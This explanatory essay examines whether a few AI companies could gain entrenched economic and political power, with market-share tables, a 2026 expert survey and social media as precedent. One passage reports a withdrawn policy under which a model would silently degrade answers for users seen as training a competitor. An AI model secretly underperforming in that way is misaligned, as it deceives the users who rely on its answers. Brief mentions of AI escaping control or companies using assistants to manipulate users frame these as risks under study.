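# Corporate Concentration of Power through AI, and the Precedent of Social Media Harms

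## What the concern claims and who holds it

The concern about corporate concentration of power through AI is that the few companies building the most capable AI will gain economic and political power that nobody can later take back. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are usually called frontier AI. People who share the concern often cite social media as a precedent. They say that the companies behind Instagram, TikTok and YouTube harmed young people's mental health and were slow to answer for it, and that some of the same companies, including Meta and Google, now build AI.

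Few writers lay the argument out from start to finish. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. A few companies control frontier AI.
2. These companies hold detailed profiles of their users, which make it costly for customers to leave and give the companies influence over them.
3. Wealth on this scale buys political power.
4. AI weakens the checks that wore down earlier monopolies, such as new rivals, workers who could strike and voters whom governments needed.
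5. The record of the social media platforms shows that companies of this kind do not restrain themselves.

The conclusion is that the companies' power could become entrenched and that they could use it against the public. These are separate claims, since a company might dominate for a century and treat everyone decently, or abuse its position for five years and then lose it. Proponents use the platforms' record to argue that a dominant company would not treat the public decently, and the claim about weakened checks to argue that it would not soon lose its position.

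### Basic terms

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing its customers. Even a firm with a large market share may lack this power if its customers can easily leave. Contestability is how easily a new or smaller firm can displace the leader. Power is entrenched when it lasts because its holder weakens the forces that would end it. A company entrenches itself by buying up every promising rival, but not by simply continuing to make the best product. Political power is the ability to shape what a government does or to stop it from acting.

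A market can be concentrated without its leader being entrenched. Myspace dominated social networking in the United States in 2006, but Facebook had overtaken it by 2009. Great wealth also does not guarantee political power. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before what would have been the largest stock market debut in history, and Ant could not stop them.

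Contestability is the hardest of the five to define, because a rival product may exist but be useless to the person who needs it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, therefore treats contestability as a practical condition. It argues that concentrated power does the most harm where people cannot understand a decision that affects them, negotiate its terms, switch provider or get a review. The paper adds that none of this makes abuse inevitable.

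The argument that economic power leads to political power predates AI. In 2017, the economist Luigi Zingales argued that a firm that dominates its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to do so, and that the two kinds of power then reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites this feedback loop as a reason to care about who controls the inputs to AI, apart from their cost.

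### Three neighbouring fears

This concern does not depend on AI systems escaping human control and pursuing goals nobody gave them, which is a separate fear that is easily confused with it. In its purest form, the corporate concern assumes that the AI does exactly what its owner wants and that the owner is the problem. Sanders and Schneier (2026) emphasize this point in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, where they ask readers to distinguish the technology from the political and economic system around it.

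Another fear is that a government will use AI to seize or keep power, for example through mass surveillance or armies of autonomous drones that never refuse an order. A third is misuse by outsiders, such as a terrorist who uses a model to help make a biological weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats mechanisms like these separately because they may have different causes and need different safeguards.

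The safeguards can conflict with each other. Restricting the best models to a few well-guarded companies makes it harder for terrorists to use them, but it also gives those companies more control. Much of the disagreement among the people quoted below is about how to weigh these two effects.

### A moderate version and a strong one

The moderate version of the concern is about unfair markets and captured politics. Customers pay too much or get worse terms, smaller firms cannot establish themselves, and lawmakers put large companies ahead of voters. These harms are reversible, as when American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, argues that a monopoly or oligopoly in AI agents, the assistants that book, buy and fill in forms on a person's behalf, would put extraordinary power in the hands of a few corporations.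 Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, fears a return to the tainted democracy of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century in the United States, when railway and oil fortunes dominated politics.

In the strong version of the concern, a few people are permanently in charge. That would require permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as humanity losing both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, perhaps while living in comfort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how companies or countries at the technological frontier might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) sets the threshold at fewer than 25 people controlling the future.

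The two versions depend on different premises. The moderate one requires few companies (premise 1) and wealth that buys influence (premise 3). User profiles (premise 2) strengthen it but aren't essential, since scarce chips or exclusive deals could keep customers from leaving just as well. The platforms' record (premise 5) is the reason to expect abuse. The moderate version doesn't need premise 4, because ordinary monopolies have done plenty of damage while the usual checks still worked.

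The strong version fails without premise 4, because no company can stay in charge permanently, however rich it gets, if new rivals, strikes, elections and courts can still constrain it. It also needs a severe form of premise 1, because several companies of equal strength would check one another unless they colluded. It depends little on user profiles, since a company with an overwhelming technical lead would not have to rely on its customers' inertia. It does not strictly need the platforms' record either, because permanent rule by a few people is objectionable even if they are kind. The social media precedent, whatever its worth, is therefore mainly evidence for the moderate version.

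AI might weaken the old checks by replacing human labour. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, observes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. People have leverage because they can withhold their work. If AI does the work, they lose that leverage, and the implicit bargain behind democracy may stop holding. AI might also weaken the checks by accelerating its own development. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader's advantage may compound until nobody can catch up. Amodei raises this danger with authoritarian states in mind, but the same logic applies to companies.

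The reply is that votes do not depend on wages. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, accepts that, as things stand, there is a good chance the returns from automation will go to the few companies that own the technology, but it argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate. It also says that where the gains will end up is a hard and unsettled question for economists. The formal right to vote would survive in almost any scenario. The deepest disagreement in the debate is probably over whether politicians would still have reason to listen to voters whom the economy no longer needed.

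### Who holds it, and in what words

The bluntest statement of the concern comes from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, published in The Guardian in July 2026, Schneier and Sanders (2026) called the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies the "greatest existential risk facing society today". They applauded local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, but thought its goals were too modest. American companies were spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres in 2026, by their figures, and the market for enterprise software alone is roughly twice that size. They argued that the companies' real aim is to capture the value that whole industries now create, from software to law.

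Schneier and Sanders use the word "existential", but they hold a moderate version of the concern. In writing on AI risk, the word normally means extinction or something equally permanent, and they do not argue that corporate power will be permanent. Their proposed remedies, which include state regulation, a tax on AI computation and public financing of elections, all assume that voters can still get their way. They also allow that demand for huge data centres may fade as smaller models run on people's own devices.

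Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has voiced the concern. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions about AI (Rogelberg, 2026). In an essay the following January, he ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democratic governments, undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. He argued that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state but could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". In a separate passage on government propaganda, he compared AI with TikTok and judged that an agent which had got to know someone over years would be a far more powerful influence.

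Amodei treats wealth as a separate problem. In the Gilded Age, John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of US economic output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, less than the roughly $700 billion Elon Musk had when Amodei wrote. If AI develops as its makers hope, Amodei expects personal fortunes "well into the trillions", which could let a small group effectively control government policy. His tone was calmer in February, when *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was citing the East India Company as a firm that took on the features of a state, and worrying that it was unsafe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies.

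Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity, raises the concern about AI research in his July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but rejects the inference that a handful of private companies should therefore decide who may work on frontier AI. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. Konwinski's objection is that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make," not that they chose badly. He also offers the early internet as a hopeful precedent, arguing that telecom and computing incumbents had strong incentives to make it a closed system but failed because particular engineers kept its protocols open.

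Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also worries that a handful of companies or people will end up controlling AI, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). He suspects that fear of losing control of the technology could bring this about by persuading people to give up liberty for safety, which Wheatley took as a dig at Amodei. In an August post summarised in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei conceded that AI structurally tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as their builders spend more resources on them. He thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips.

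If Amodei is right about that, opening the models would spread power less than Konwinski hopes. Konwinski partly agrees, since the shared research institution he wants would need frontier-scale computing power.

The executives' statements show that the concern is not confined to the industry's opponents, but they are poor evidence that it is correct. An admission against one's own interest is usually good evidence, and Amodei insists that warning about risks does nothing for sales. But Schneier and Sanders think Anthropic and OpenAI both profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important challenge. Konwinski has an interest too, as a founder of a company that competes with some of the firms he criticises.

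### The 2026 expert survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey of opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those in which they claimed expertise, spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

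The five risks with the highest average severity, if governments and companies carry on as they are, were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
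| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

Power centralisation ranks fourth, but the gaps are tiny and the intervals overlap, so it is fairer to place it in a leading group than to rely on its exact rank. When experts from all fields picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation and about three-quarters left it out. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, at 26.8%.

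When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume sensible, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics dropped by 10 points, to 7%. The estimate for power centralisation dropped by about 7 points, to 11%, although it had started higher. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to collect its benefits. Another, discussing who should deal with AI's harms, drew a comparison with social media, arguing that individuals share the falsehoods but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

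There are good reasons to treat the 18% with caution. Only 80 panellists claimed expertise in power centralisation, and people who study a danger tend to rate it highly. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower than the word suggests. One expert pointed out that job losses would reach it if a million software engineers with $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year.

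The biggest problem is the broad definition. Panellists rated the concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups" and the resulting inequality. This includes governments as well as companies, and unfairness as well as domination, so an expert worried about the Chinese state and one worried about OpenAI would have given the same answer. Panellists also considered only a five-year horizon, so they were not estimating the odds of anything permanent.

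## How few companies make the most capable AI

The argument's first premise is that a few companies control frontier AI. The number depends on what is counted, so the industry's critics and defenders can both cite accurate figures. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three run most of the world's cloud computing, about five have the resources to compete for the best model, and 47 were developing language models in April 2026.

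### Shares at each layer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

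The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* calculated the index for most layers of the industry, using the data available in July 2026:

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
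| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Models, by use on one platform | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Nvidia sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of accelerator, in 2023. The two figures may not cover quite the same market, but Nvidia has clearly stayed dominant.

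ASML is the purest monopolist in the AI supply chain, though few people who warn about corporate power have it in mind. It builds no AI, sells its chipmaking machines to a handful of companies, and needs a licence from the Dutch government to export the best ones. A supplier like this can still do great damage if it stops delivering. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 1% of a product's cost raises the total by only about 1%, but losing an essential input stops production. *Artificial Intelligence* therefore treats lost supply, more than high prices, as the main danger from the raw materials at the start of the chain. Chipmakers need gallium, for example, and China produces about 99% of the world's newly made supply. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

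The cloud layer, where companies rent out computing power, has three leaders. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Over the previous year, Amazon had lost three percentage points and Google had gained three. These newer shares put the HHI at about 1,350. The OECD brief gives the top three a combined 74% in 2023, but it may use a different definition of the market.

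Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of AI computing power, because much of it comes from ordinary databases and websites, and because Meta uses its huge stock of chips mainly for itself. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates who owns the world's AI chips, converting each type into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some owners, but they suggest that AI computing became more concentrated while the cloud market did not.

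Data has no agreed unit for measuring market share, but one substitute is to count business ties. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents, and used a language model to extract the relationships they described. The best-connected 10% of companies accounted for 71% of the ties involving data, compared with 86% for computing hardware and 85% for models. This count gives a small pilot project the same weight as a billion-dollar contract and leaves out deals that the companies kept private.

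Competing AI companies can rely on the same data supplier. Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data, has worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, gaining a large stake in a supplier that its rivals also used.

The low score of 1,150 for models probably understates concentration. It comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. People who use such a service are the most inclined to shop around, and the data leave out ordinary chatbot users and large companies with direct contracts. *Artificial Intelligence* also reports a lower score, about 490, based on how many "frontier" models each developer released. That count includes 164 models in 2025, or about three a week, which is far too many for all of them to have been among the most capable in the world.

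Counting the companies that can afford to compete gives a better estimate of the number of serious contenders. Epoch AI identifies five developers as having the most resources: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Money does not guarantee a leading model, so fewer companies may be at the very top at any given time.

The app layer is the hardest to measure because its products vary so much, from chatbot subscriptions to coding assistants to AI summaries above search results. OpenAI was the clear leader among chatbots in mid-2023. The OECD is now concerned about how apps reach users. A company that already owns a phone operating system, a search engine or an office suite can make its own assistant the default, or bundle it with something people already pay for. A rival with a better model may struggle to reach those users.

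### Why costs favour a few firms

A foundation model, a large model that its builders train once and then adapt to many uses, is expensive to develop, but answering each additional question with it costs little. Suppose, for illustration, that development costs $10 billion, each unit of use costs $1 to serve, and customers want 10 billion units. If a single firm serves them all, development adds $1 to the cost of each unit, so its average cost is $2.

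If five equal firms instead each develop their own model and each sell 2 billion units, development adds $5 per unit and the average cost is $6. Together they spend $60 billion to supply what one firm could supply for $20 billion. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could.

The example compares costs but leaves out the prices customers pay. A monopolist with a cost of $2 might charge $8, and customers would then be better off with five wasteful rivals charging $6.50. In the example, the five models are also identical, but in practice rivals try different approaches, and one model may turn out much better than the others.

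The result also depends on the size of the market. If demand grows to 100 billion units, the single firm's average cost drops to $1.10 and that of the five firms to $1.50. The monopoly's cost advantage shrinks from $4 a unit to 40 cents, which leaves room for several firms. But a bigger market also makes it worthwhile to spend more on a better model. If development costs rise tenfold too, to $100 billion, the averages return to $2 and $6. Competition on quality can therefore keep the number of firms small even as demand grows.

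The example also assumes that a firm pays for development once, but a leading model may be out of date within months, and the leader has to pay again to stay ahead. That makes its lead less secure, but it also shuts out firms that cannot keep paying. The example further assumes that one firm can serve everybody, when it may run out of chips. Demand for tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A shortage leaves customers for weaker firms, provided that those firms have chips.

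*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the best-known version of the cost argument. It cites economies of scale and also economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A company with a good general model can adapt it for lawyers, doctors and programmers at modest extra cost, while a company that serves only lawyers must recover the whole cost of its model from them. Early leaders also attract users whose activity may help improve the product.

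The inputs are also scarce. A newcomer has to bid against some of the richest companies in the world for chips, exclusive rights to data, and the few people who have experience training the largest models. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, while competition among less capable models would be intense.

Vertical integration, where one firm owns several stages of supply, has raised particular concern. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, builds models and owns Search and Android, through which many people encounter those models. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely thanks to its own chips, called TPUs. Integration can lower costs, since Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on the chips it designs itself. It also lets a company disadvantage rivals,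 for instance by charging them more for computing than its own model team pays, or by favouring its own app.

Three years later, Vipra and Korinek's forecast has held up in part. They allowed for either a single producer or a small number, and the market now has a small number. OpenAI did not turn its 2023 lead into a monopoly. Because the forecast covers both outcomes, we can't infer from its partial success whether the small number will shrink to one.

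Mark Jamison thinks the alarm about concentration is mostly misplaced. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) disputes the assumption that large companies automatically mean less innovation. Development costs support his view up to a point, because if progress requires $10 billion projects, an industry of small firms will not achieve it. His argument challenges the claim that concentration harms customers, but it does not dispute that few companies control frontier AI, and even assumes something like it.

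### Prices, turnover and spending

The OECD brief offers the best recent evidence that competition is working. It uses what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which differs from frontier AI in the usual sense. For each month, the brief scores the quality of every language model on the market with a weighted index of common benchmarks and records the price per token that developers pay to use it through the cloud. A model is on the frontier if no other model offers at least the same quality for less money.

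Suppose one model scores 90 and costs $10 per million tokens, a second scores 70 and costs $1, and a third scores 65 and costs $2. The first two are on the frontier because each is the best available at its price. The third is not, because the second scores higher and costs less.

The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and developers typically kept a place on it for only a few months. Established technology giants and specialist newcomers both gained and lost places. This is good evidence of rivalry, but it does not mean that eight companies make the most capable AI, because the developer of the second model in the example counts towards the eight even though its product is far from the best. In the same brief, the OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few large sellers dominate it.

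The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index estimates what it costs to buy the same performance at different dates, because an ordinary average of prices would be misleading when models keep improving. For example, if a given level of performance cost $10 in January 2024 and an equally good model cost $2 in April 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by 80%, even if the newest and best model still cost $10.

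A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The OECD accepts that the effective cost of using AI may be rising for heavy users.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they appear, because better chips and more efficient software lower the cost of running a model, and even a monopolist usually cuts its price somewhat when its costs fall. Measuring how much competition contributed would require the companies' profit margins on each model. The rapid turnover among the most capable models is harder to explain without competition.

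Spending figures suggest concentration. The OECD cites a forecast that capital spending by the five largest US technology firms would rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $660 billion in 2026. By late October that forecast looked low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that four firms, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

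Not all of this money goes to AI, but the sums show how far behind a newcomer would start. They are also a sign of rivalry, since a firm that did not fear being overtaken would have less reason to raise its budget mid-year. If the spending gives one firm a lasting lead, that firm will become a monopolist, but if the firms keep matching each other, customers may get plenty of cheap computing.

### When the leaders keep overtaking each other

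Roughly three or four companies now lead frontier AI, and each usually holds first place for a few months before another takes it. People disagree about whether to call this market concentrated or competitive.

The market for the most capable AI is concentrated by any standard measure. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and one split equally among three scores 3,333. Both are well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the leader has limited market power, because customers who dislike its prices can move to a model that is nearly as good. Switching may become harder as assistants gather more information about their users.

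It is harder to tell whether the market is also open to new entrants. Turnover within a group of four shows that its members can displace one another, but not that an outsider could. Boeing and Airbus have competed fiercely for decades to sell the most large passenger jets, yet no newcomer has come close to either.

Newcomers have done better in AI than in aircraft. xAI was founded in 2023 and is now among the five developers with the most resources. But its founder, Elon Musk, is one of the richest people in the world, and it now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Its rise shows that a newcomer with enormous backing can reach the top group, but a talented team with ordinary funding may find it much harder.

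Frontier AI is therefore concentrated but competitive, and mainly those who are already rich can enter the market. That is enough for the first premise of the moderate version of the concern to hold, though it weakens the prediction that customers will soon face monopoly prices. Four rivals may also want the same things from lawmakers. The strong version requires one company, or a few acting together, to get far ahead of everyone else. Leads of a few months make that less likely, unless AI that speeds up its developer's own research can lengthen them.

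### Open-weight and Chinese models

Much of the competition from outside the leading group comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the most capable of these had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. That gap was still short, though slightly wider than in October 2025.

Many of the most widely used open-weight models are Chinese. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that they accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, while American developers had 33%. In the study's broad 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 models and American ones released 68. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch models, so the 66% is a poor estimate of the Chinese share of all AI use. But it does show that developers who compare models freely often choose one that anybody can download.

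In the cost example, a company that hosts a published model pays the $1 to serve each unit but none of the $10 billion for development. Many hosts can offer the same model, so competition pushes its price down towards $1. The developer of a closed model can charge extra only for what its product does better. A company sorting invoices may pay nothing extra for a four-month lead, while one trying to find security flaws before criminals do may pay a lot. This fits Vipra and Korinek's expectation of fierce competition behind the frontier.

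It is less clear how long the pressure will last. A developer that publishes one model has no duty to publish the next, and someone has to pay for development even if users do not. For security reasons, some businesses and governments will not use Chinese models, so they have fewer choices than the OpenRouter figures suggest. Most of the competition is also between two countries. When developers are grouped by nationality, the HHI rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, close to the 5,000 of a market split equally between two countries. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, so it may change.

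### Rivals with the same landlords

Competition between models may matter less if the competitors all depend on the same suppliers. Epoch AI found that many AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have got almost all their computing power from its five big owners. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud owners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are therefore in the best position to win the AI race. Whichever lab builds the best model will need more computing power and will probably rent it from one of them.

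Cloud owners are often shareholders in AI developers too. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google has also invested in Anthropic while competing with it. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a news report that Cen and colleagues collected. Such a stake gives the investor a share of the developer's profits even if the investor's own models are less successful. It may also give the investor some influence, though a minority shareholder cannot dictate what the company does.

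When a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, the developer can spend the money on the chipmaker's products, which makes demand look stronger than it would be otherwise. Nvidia and OpenAI, for example, signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was saying that the figure had never been a commitment, and another report put the likely deal at roughly $20 billion.

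Cen and colleagues conclude that the network of ties is becoming more concentrated even as more organisations join it. They found that ties have become more unequally distributed and that the best-connected tenth of companies has a growing share of them. However, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI also rose, which suggests less concentration. One explanation is that the number of important companies is growing, but the number of minor ones is growing faster.

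Several facts weaken the landlord argument. A lab that can rent computing from more than one company can bargain, and the labs have been adding suppliers. By April 2026, according to the reports in Cen and colleagues' collection, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI was also offering its models through Google's cloud. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, so that it would own more of its computing and rent less. In the third quarter, Anthropic appeared for the first time among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure, with 2% of the market, alongside SpaceX with 3%.

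Cloud companies also need the AI labs that rent their computing power, although perhaps less than the labs need them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 processors and Anthropic probably had more than a million, yet most of the world's AI computing power probably went to uses other than frontier development. A cloud company that lost a big lab as a customer could rent much of that capacity to someone else, but a new AI developer with enough money could also rent it.

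Counting model developers overstates how many independent centres of power there are, because many developers rent computing from cloud companies. This dependence does not mean that the cloud companies act together. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same developers, and each would gain if another mistreated its customers. The danger would be greater if all three favoured their own models at once, or if there were fewer cloud companies.

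### What an investment bust would do

Many people expect the present level of AI spending to end in a bust. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

A crash in AI could leave fewer companies in control of the industry, as happened with American railways. After the financial panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of the failed lines into a few large systems, so the tracks survived under the control of fewer people. In AI, the companies most exposed to a crash are those that depend on investors' money or heavy borrowing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft earn large profits from shopping,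 advertising and software, and could buy failed rivals' chips and hire their staff at a discount.

John Dinsdale, the analyst behind the cloud market shares that Haranas reports, also expects the newer cloud companies to consolidate and many of them to struggle to make a profit. The consolidation would happen even without a general crash. These companies make the market look more open today, but they are also the most likely to disappear from it.

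In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and after many of them failed, the next generation of internet companies got cheap capacity. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an essay from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that an AI bust is less likely to help newcomers in this way. The owners of AI infrastructure are, it argues, better placed than their predecessors to take a share of what the technology earns. They collect the profits if their investments succeed and buy up weaker firms if they don't. Chips also lose value much faster than rails or cables, so cheap leftover chips would help newcomers for a shorter time.

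Princeton CITP sees open-weight models as a possible exception, because they would remain available to everyone after a crash. In the cost example, if a bust left behind a good free model, later firms would not have to spend the $10 billion, although they would still need computers to run it. How much Wheeler's scenario should worry us also depends on which companies the crash hits. The largest companies have committed the most money, and shareholders who had just lost heavily on data centres might not let them buy more. Competition authorities could also block the biggest purchases, as long as they acted before the rivals had closed.

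## User profiles as a source of lasting advantage and influence

The argument's second premise is that detailed user profiles make it hard for people to leave an AI company and give the company influence over them. These two claims need separate evidence, because a company might keep its customers without changing their opinions, or influence people who could easily leave.

### What a profile contains

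A user profile is the information a company stores or infers about one person. People provide some of it themselves, such as the age they give when signing up. The company records more as they use its products, including what they search for, where they are and how long they watch a video. It infers the rest, for example that a woman who reads about morning sickness and compares prams is probably pregnant, even if she has told nobody. These inferences can be wrong, and the person rarely gets a chance to correct them.

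Chatbots collect more personal information than search engines do, because people explain their circumstances in conversation. Someone searching for trains to Leeds reveals her destination, but when discussing the same trip with a chatbot she may also mention that her father is ill, that money is tight and that she is avoiding her brother. An assistant with a memory stores such details and uses them in later conversations.

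AI agents need still more personal information, since they cannot act for someone without access to that person's affairs. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* gives the example of renewing a driving licence. The agent might have to fill in the form, schedule a test and apply for a disability placard or a reduced fee, which would require access to the person's calendar, medical records and bank statements.

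In *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) reports that Instagram's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages they share with it. Someone who pastes a group chat into the chatbot for advice may therefore add to the profiles of friends who have never used it.

### What the companies do with it

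Meta has most openly tied AI conversations to advertising. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's exchanges with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. It gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and might then see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month at the time. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can adjust their advertising preferences but cannot opt out of the practice.

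Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show people advertisements. That rules out the crudest abuses, but the restriction is hard to enforce because conversations about other topics can reveal the same information. A request for low-sugar recipes, for example, may be a good clue that someone has diabetes.

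OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, starting with American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see users' conversations. OpenAI can still match ads to the subject of a chat, which gives it a new reason to learn what its users want to buy.

In the same month, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on the Gmail, photos and search history Google already holds for a person, if that person switches it on. Colville lists 29 Google products around this feature and 18 Microsoft products around its assistant, Copilot. Some of these products matter mainly because they steer people towards the assistant, so the totals are not counts of data sources. Even so, no start-up has a comparable range of products.

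Companies also use conversations to train later models. By late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained on consumers' chats unless the user declined, but did not train on business customers' chats by default. Training and memory affect competition differently, because training on millions of chats improves the model for every user, including new ones, while storing one person's history improves the product only for that person.

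### Whether everyone's data keeps rivals out

In a data feedback loop, people's use of a product generates data that improves it, and the better product attracts more use. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, sees such a loop among AI agents. Its *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market for agents in May 2026. The more people use an agent, the more its maker learns about what they ask for and whether the answers satisfy them. A company that can place its agent in a phone or an office suite gets this information without users having to change their habits.

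Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data is generated and who can access it, more than from owning a large amount of existing data. Radsch's case study is Google Search, which a US court ruled an illegal monopoly in 2024.

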